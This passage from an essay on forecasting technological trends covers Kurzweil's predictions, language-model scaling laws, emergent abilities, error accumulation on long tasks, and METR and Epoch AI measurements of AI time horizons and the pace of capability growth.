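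Heat was the main obstacle to raising clock speeds, so manufacturers built processors that do many calculations at once. Calculations per dollar kept rising, but programs that had to work one step at a time gained much less. A forecast that extended the clock-speed trend would have been wrong by a factor of about 240, even though other exponential trends in the same industry continued.

Forecasters have also expected trends to level off sooner than they did. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the International Energy Agency predicted each year in its World Energy Outlook that solar installations would stop accelerating, and each year they kept growing at about the same rate. United Nations demographers similarly erred by repeatedly predicting that the decline in birth rates was about to ease.

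The essay recommends studying the process that produces the trend. An engineer could have calculated the limit of the last aircraft engines, and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay for the next kind. For someone who understands nothing about the process, the essay suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that is t years old has a probability of t/(t + s) of lasting another s years, so a 40-year-old trend would have a 95% chance of lasting two more years, and a four-year-old trend a 67% chance. The rule ignores physical limits and budgets, so it would have given the airspeed trend good odds of continuing just before that trend ended.

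### More researchers for each doubling

Chip density is the standard example of a long exponential trend, and sustaining it has taken more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's report on an earlier draft, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), puts the fall in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, each two-year doubling requires about 14% more researchers than the one before.

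For chip density, the figures imply that p, the strength of feedback in the equation dW/dt = c·W^p, is about 0.8. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, density would therefore eventually grow only as the fifth power of time.

The researchers in these figures had better computers every year, so the estimate already includes much of computing's contribution to its own improvement. But it assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If they often duplicate one another's work, p is closer to 1.

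The finding also conflicts with Kurzweil's explanation of acceleration, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. If research effort played the same role for chips, an 18-fold increase would have made density grow 18 times as fast. Instead, the growth rate stayed roughly the same.

A defender of Kurzweil can reply that his theory already counts rising investment as feedback. This is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' explanation that exponential growth has continued because rising research effort has offset falling productivity. Growth can continue this way as long as the number of researchers keeps rising, which it cannot do forever unless machines take over some of the research. But needing an extra 14% of research effort per doubling slows progress only gradually, so it matters very little to a forecast for the next two years, though a great deal to one for 2100.

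Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether exponential growth is a sensible baseline. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, so one more doubling adds far more transistors per chip than the first did and, unsurprisingly, takes more people. This objection rightly defends the researchers, who have not become less capable, but it does not support the theory of accelerating returns, which requires growth in proportion to what already exists.

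### Choosing what to count

These studies could find slowdowns and errors because they measured something definite, such as dollars per watt. Even Moore's law can be vague about what is being measured. In 2002 the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi argued that people used the law loosely and that many of their claims about it lacked empirical support. Kurzweil published a reply defending exponential growth. He had already said in his 2001 essay that transistor counts were too narrow a measure because they miss design improvements, such as keeping frequently used data close to the processor. Calculations per dollar include those improvements.

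Technological milestones have no standard unit of measurement, so estimates of the rate of innovation depend heavily on which events people include and how they group them. Kurzweil wrote that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth, and he estimated that the rate of innovation was doubling every decade. The forecaster Theodore Modis and the physicist Jonathan Huebner, using different approaches, both concluded that it would be falling by the late 2010s.

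Memory can also, by itself, make change appear to accelerate. Someone who divides recent history more finely than the distant past might pick events from about 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps between them shrink from 500 to 250 to 125 years, which looks like steady acceleration towards the present. Someone choosing events the same way in 1900 would have found acceleration towards 1900. In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham told a London conference that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated" in fifty years. He may have been right, but a list of events chosen this way could not have shown it.

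Dates extrapolated from milestones are equally hard to check. In 1983 the astronomer Gerald Hawkins listed what he called mindsteps, including writing, printing and the computer, and derived an equation that put the next one in 2021. Supporters could nominate several events from around that year, but the equation provides no way to decide whether any of them counts.

### Kurzweil's dated predictions

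Kurzweil made many predictions that people can check, including three about the hardware and software of machine intelligence.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2019 in his 1999 book, about 2023 in the 2001 essay | Late by his own estimate of the brain |
| Moore's law ends | By 2019 | Denser chips kept arriving, though more slowly |
| Computers read on their own and model what they read | 2010s | Roughly on time |

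Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second at standard precision. Its price is close to $1,000 in 2001 dollars, and its speed is about 1/240 of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, 2 × 10^16. The card is about eight times faster at the low precision that neural networks can use, which reduces the gap to about 30-fold. The low-precision comparison is arguably fairer because Kurzweil counted neural-network calculations. At his later doubling time of sixteen months, his prediction was six and a half to eleven years early.

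Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, but the doubling time did not shrink to 11 months as his formula predicted. Measured from the value his formula gives for 2000, the card implies a doubling every 15 to 18 months, depending on the precision.

Three-dimensional circuits, his sixth paradigm, have only partly arrived. Manufacturers now stack silicon memory in layers, but the carbon nanotubes he had in mind did not replace silicon. Most of the gain came from redesigning silicon processors to do more calculations in parallel.

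The prediction about reading was more accurate. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on several thousand books in 2018 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Such programs can summarize documents and answer questions about them, though it is debatable whether they "model" the knowledge in a text.

Three predictions are a small and selective sample, and Kurzweil scored his own record very favourably. Of his predictions for 2009, he counted 102 of 108 as correct on one list and 127 of 147 on another. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 89 of the 108 entirely correct.

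In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book. The scale had five points, from true to false. Among nine volunteers who worked with him directly, 42% of ratings were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%.

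Part of the gap comes from how people divide and interpret the predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Counted separately, these are one failure and one easy success. Predictions that depend on the same assumption can also succeed or fail together, so the number correct can exaggerate the evidence in either direction. Armstrong thought even 30% correct was well above chance for such specific claims, although there is no agreed figure for chance.

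Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that Kurzweil's predictions were surprisingly good but that his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

His predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Every assessor rejected the claim that fully convincing artificial touch would be widely available. They gave one of the best scores to his prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about privacy.

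Some of the failed predictions may only have been early. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019* includes his prediction that people would begin to have relationships with automated personalities as companions and teachers, which fits the chatbots of the 2020s better than anything on sale in 2019. People have suggested that Kurzweil's dates are about ten years too early, or that events take twice as long as he expects. If the first is right, most of his predictions for 2019 should hold by 2029, and if the second is right, by 2039.

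Of Kurzweil's predictions about hardware and abilities, his dates for language technology held up best. In a 2020 comment on Armstrong's assessment, a reader observed that speech recognition, transcription and translation had become good enough only in the previous few years, close to Kurzweil's dates, while he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology. The reader added that nobody in 1999 could have predicted these successes by extrapolating from the performance of existing translation and speech programs. Kurzweil's dates for virtual reality and artificial touch were badly wrong, so he was not reliable at dating abilities in general. His best-known prediction about abilities, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, is not yet due.

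The successes with language also fit poorly with Kurzweil's expectation that cheap brain-scale hardware would come before the software. Fluent chatbots arrived while $1,000 still bought only a small fraction of the computing power he estimated for the brain. Their developers spent many millions of dollars running thousands of processors together for months instead of waiting for the price to fall. When chatbots became fluent depended on the price of computing, but also on how much developers chose to spend and how well their training methods turned computing power into ability.

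## What more computing power buys in a language model

Kurzweil's curves track how much calculation a dollar buys, but not what a language model gains from more calculation. Researchers measure that gain by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and comparing how well they predict text. The best-known formula for the gain comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), for which a team at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models.

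### A formula for prediction error

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss for each token in the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and L is the average over all tokens. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

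The other letters stand for the following:

- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network. A/N^a is the error that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text. B/D^b is the error that comes from limited training.
- E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. Nobody can always predict a writer's next word, so E is above zero.

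The size and data terms together make up the reducible error. The constants come from fitting the formula to the training runs, and the published values needed correcting.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

For the second row, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original values fitted the data badly because the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding b to 0.28 made the fit worse. The original values also implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected values imply about 20, which matches the ratio the team used for its flagship model, Chinchilla.

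That ratio has held up in later checks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15% from those given by a standard formula, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. The form of the 2022 paper's scaling formula is less certain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that it fits poorly compared with more flexible statistical methods, and *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that a newer formula extrapolated more accurately to a larger model.

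Extrapolation can still work across large differences in computing power. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations. If N and D each grow with the square root of computing power, a hundredfold increase allows ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. The table applies the corrected values to Chinchilla and to two larger models in the same proportions.

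| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

The first hundredfold increase in computing power cuts the reducible error to 44% of its starting value, or to about 50% with the original constants. Total loss falls by only 4.5%, because most of it is E, the irreducible error. Halving the reducible error takes about 49 times the computing power.

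### What later work revised

Scaling laws for language models became influential through an earlier study at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). It found that loss follows a power law in model size, in data and in computing power, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents were small, so doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and doubling efficiently used computing power lowered it by about 3.4%.

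"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers moved in this direction, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The advice lasted until 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

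DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The corrected formula puts the two models' losses only 1.3% apart. It also implies that a model in Chinchilla's proportions could have matched Gopher's loss with about 43% of the computing power, without better hardware.

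Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn the vocabulary into numbers, which make up a large share of the small models they mostly studied. They also fitted a curve without the floor E. Total loss then appears to fall in proportion to computing power raised to −0.05, while the reducible error in the Chinchilla formula falls in proportion to computing power raised to −0.178.

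*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may train a small model on far more text, because a small model costs less to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends this reasoning to systems that generate several answers to each question.

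### Small errors and long tasks

A fall of a few percent in loss sounds trivial, but small improvements can matter a great deal in long tasks. Errors accumulate, so a model that gets each step right with probability p completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length at which it has an even chance:

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be about 693 steps long for the same chance of success. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the feasible length. The required reliability matters just as much. To have a 99% chance of finishing, a model with 99.9% accuracy per step is limited to tasks of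 about 10 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula by assuming constant accuracy, independent errors and no self-correction. The researchers then tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

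All but the smallest models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to have the correct total. By the formula, that corresponds to about 95% accuracy per step, so its accuracy must have dropped as the task went on. Larger models lasted considerably longer, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

The researchers found one cause of errors by inserting mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, so one error made others more likely. Larger models did better with a long, correct record, but a faulty one still hurt their performance. Qwen3 models trained to write out their thinking did not have this weakness.

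Thinking also let models do more in one turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek's V3 failed at four additions, whereas R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, managed more than 100. Among leading 2025 models, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. A short test could not separate the two models, even though GPT-5 could add about five times as many numbers.

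Adding numbers is much easier than research or programming, where a model must choose among many possible actions. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. However, a model that notices and corrects its errors can go further than the formula predicts. The experiments support the idea that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete, but they don't show how much more useful work a given drop in training loss would produce.

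### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described cases where abilities did not improve smoothly, even though a smooth fall in loss might suggest they would. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Such abilities would make trend forecasts unreliable, because reasoning could appear without warning or fail to appear when expected.

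In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the choice of metric creates the sudden jumps in language models' scores. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As accuracy per token rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. The score jumps even though accuracy per token improves steadily. A metric that gives partial credit removes the jump.

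For a user, however, a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the dispute is therefore about what counts as mastering a task as well as the mathematics of the metric. A sudden rise in fully correct answers can matter in practice even when a researcher could have predicted it.

Partial-credit metrics can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four equally likely options, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, much better than the average of 1.5 for a model that always puts 100% on the first option, yet neither identifies the right answer better than chance. The same study found that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss drops below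 a threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics.

More direct evidence comes from watching individual models during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size, each from different random starting values. They tracked a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token, on a task that required continuing a repeated sequence. The probability stayed very low and then jumped. The timing of the jump varied between runs, and some of the smaller models never learned the task, but larger models learned it earlier on average and more reliably.

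The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. When the researchers copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the version saved just before it, that earlier version gained most of the ability. The jump on these tasks was therefore not merely an effect of how they were scored. But the models had at most 410 million parameters and the tasks were simple, so the experiment is weak evidence of how reasoning develops in a model thousands of times larger.

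Chance also affects how performance appears to change with model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models of the same size, trained to add numbers, split into one group that could handle longer sums than those in training and another that could not. A researcher who trains one model at each size might therefore see gradual improvement or a sudden jump by chance. When a developer trains only one model at the largest size, part of an apparent breakthrough may be luck.

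The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works. A scaling law can therefore predict average prediction error well without showing when a particular ability will appear.

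### How fast the inputs are growing

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reviews AI growth trends and collects estimates for the main inputs.

| Quantity | Change per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4 times | 6 months |
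| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 6 times | 5 to 8 months |
| Price of reaching a fixed test score | Falls 5- to 13-fold | 3 to 5 months |

Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Switching to Chinchilla's proportions is one way to improve it, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives how much the switch saves at different compute budgets. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of five to six months for 2010 to 2024, which agrees with the figure for training runs.

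Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth in computing per dollar (1.5×), spending (2.5×) and efficiency (3×), and round the result down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". They warn that the uncertainties multiply as well. Cheaper hardware, which Kurzweil's curves track, contributes only about a sixth of this growth on a logarithmic scale.

At tenfold growth a year, the reducible error in the Chinchilla formula would halve about every 20 months. If spending stopped growing, it would halve about every two and a half years. If algorithmic progress stopped too, leaving only cheaper hardware, halving would take nearly ten years. The estimate of two and a half years is probably optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and flat budgets would slow them down.

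Developers can also use more computing power when a model answers a question. The difference between V3 and R1 on the addition task shows how much this can help, though R1's extra training also contributed. Sinha and colleagues found that longer chains of thought helped greatly, while taking a majority vote among many separate answers helped only slightly. Falling prices make long chains of thought more affordable. But a developer pays for training once and for a chain of thought every time someone asks a question, so an ability that depends on very long answers may exist for some time before most people can use it.

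### Text, money, chips and power

Increasing model size and training data at the same rate takes a great deal of text. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the text required doubles every year. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as Chinchilla. Chinchilla's training already included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, and ten times as many tokens from the same mixture would mean 34 passes. Developers can collect more web pages than DeepMind did, but Wikipedia's text is limited.

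Without new text, the formula predicts that even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892. A hundredfold increase in computing power, divided between a larger model and more text, would give a slightly lower loss. Repeating text helps somewhat, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends using the available computing power for larger models trained for fewer passes when text is scarce, the reverse of earlier advice.

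Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may get around a shortage of human text by using data that models generate themselves, in simulations or by acting in the world. This should work best where a program can check the results, because training on unchecked output can pass a model's mistakes on to its successor. The shortage could therefore hold back creative writing more than mathematics.

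Money is a firmer limit. If annual spending starts at $1 billion and grows 2.5-fold each year, it reaches about $98 billion after five years and $9.5 trillion after ten, close to a third of what the United States now produces in a year. Spending could conceivably grow at this rate for five more years if AI earns enough revenue, but not for ten unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

The supply of chips and electricity has to grow as fast as spending. Cheaper computing accounts for only a factor of 1.5 a year, so most of the growth has to come from buying more chips, and manufacturers need years to build a factory. If chips become more energy-efficient about as fast as they become cheaper, electricity use must also grow about 2.5-fold a year. A one-gigawatt data centre uses roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and after five years of such growth its successor would need the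 output of almost 100 reactors.

Genewein and colleagues think the current pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, citing investment in energy and gigawatt-scale data centres. They estimate that continuing at this pace would increase effective compute a thousandfold. They think it is equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

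### Whether the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that scaling laws show poor returns, although people often cite them as grounds for optimism. If loss is proportional to computing power to the power −0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues found, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. On this view, AI improved quickly because developers increased their spending enormously, and progress will slow when they can no longer do so.

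Halving total loss is an unreasonable target, because if the corrected formula is right, no model could get more than 8% below Chinchilla's loss. The rest comes from the unpredictability of text. Halving only the error above that floor takes 49 times the computing power, rather than a million times. That is still a large increase, and nobody knows exactly where the floor is. The two published values for the floor, E, differ by 0.12, which is most of the error above the floor that the corrected formula gives for Chinchilla. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the slope can differ from one range to another, so the law may not hold far outside the range people have measured.

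Loss is also a crude measure of reasoning. Proofs make up a tiny share of all text, so learning to complete every proof correctly would barely lower a model's average loss. A small drop in loss could come from a large gain in reasoning, but it could equally come from better guesses at names and spellings.

Defenders of scaling therefore prefer to measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. O'Neill and colleagues use this measure to project that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years, but leave open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Six years of fourfold growth in training compute would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss by about 6%. Both figures could be correct, since a small fall in errors can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. Ord's argument shows that progress takes a lot of computing power, but not that it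 is unimportant in practice.

But pretraining alone may not explain the longer tasks. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible error, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would double the length of feasible tasks about every 20 months. Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by the research group METR in which the length doubled every seven months. Either errors per step fall much faster than reducible error, or much of the gain comes from something the Chinchilla formula leaves out, such as training for reasoning.

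## Is measured AI ability growing exponentially?

The seven-month doubling that Sinha and colleagues cite comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Unlike an exam score, which cannot rise above 100%, a time horizon has no built-in maximum, so it can in principle show whether growth is exponential.

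### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, describes the method.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
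3. The model tries each task several times, using software tools, and passes or fails each attempt.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
6. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

The curve in step 4 is logistic:

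p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1 should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The line in step 6 has the form log h = a + b × date, so the doubling time is 0.69/b when the logarithms are natural.

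A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

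### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that release.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
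| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

The figure for Opus 4.6 reflects a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

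On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update that used much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The figure for GPT-6 Astra became public through press reports. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats it from the news site The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because the tasks changed again.

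The growth rate depends heavily on where the record begins.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Growth per year, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their old results in both columns. Over two years, the slowest rate in the table gives 13-fold growth and the fastest about 300-fold. Most of the change between the two suites comes from older models scoring lower on the new tasks and recent ones scoring higher, so the choice of tasks affects the growth rate as well as the level.

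The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that the faster pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of developers' computing budgets. Developers had been raising their spending on it from a small base. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than 89 days, but the two figures come from different tasks and models, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown.

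### How precise the figures are

In a March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, a METR statistician explained that the largest uncertainty in the horizon estimates comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and is often a factor of two in either direction (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, falls from 12 hours to just over seven without the public tasks, which make up 15% of the suite, mainly because the model did so well on a handful of research-engineering tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

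The human completion times are also imprecise. People had completed and timed only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of its task-length estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates contain random error, the longest ones tend to be too high. Correcting for that might lower the newest models' horizons by about 30%, though the statistician could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

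The shape of the success curve can also give a strictly better model a lower score. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattened its fitted curve and moved its 50% success point to longer tasks. When the statistician changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had even fewer tasks, with only 14 of one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none at tasks of two to four hours. The logistic curve fitted to its results gave a horizon of 59 minutes.

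These errors matter less for the trend than for any single model. An error of a factor of two equals one doubling, and the horizon doubled between seven and eight times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, so random errors of that size cannot create such a rise. A systematic error could still distort its measured speed. If METR's staff consistently overestimate how long the longer tasks take, the acceleration since 2024 will look greater than it was.

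### Points and doublings

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. It estimates a similar trend since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Progress on the index therefore looks linear.

Between the same two models, the time horizon rose about 11-fold, or three and a half doublings, if the figure for Astra is right. Each doubling corresponded to a gain of about five points on the index. The two measures can be fully consistent even though the index rises by equal steps and the time horizon by equal multiples.

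The way such indexes work helps to explain this. For a mathematics index that it scaled to be comparable with the main one, Epoch gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumed that

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Adding a fixed amount to θ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. Steady growth in points is therefore exponential growth in those odds. "AI ability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone names the quantity.

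The same proportional increase in task length can be harder for AI to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

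That may account for some of the fast growth during 2024, when the leading models were crossing the easy stretch, but not for the growth that followed. In the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from one hour to more than five, doubling about every 113 days.

### Whether progress has accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. They fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

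Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on these conditions. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

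The three measures that accelerated rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. This supports the suspicion, raised by the scaling laws, that pretraining alone does not explain why models can complete longer tasks. The fastest gains in multi-step work came after developers trained already fluent models on checkable answers, which weakens the case for inferring thought from fluency. But developers also began to let models do more computation per answer at about the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

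Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, the acceleration is an example of the feedback Kurzweil describes.

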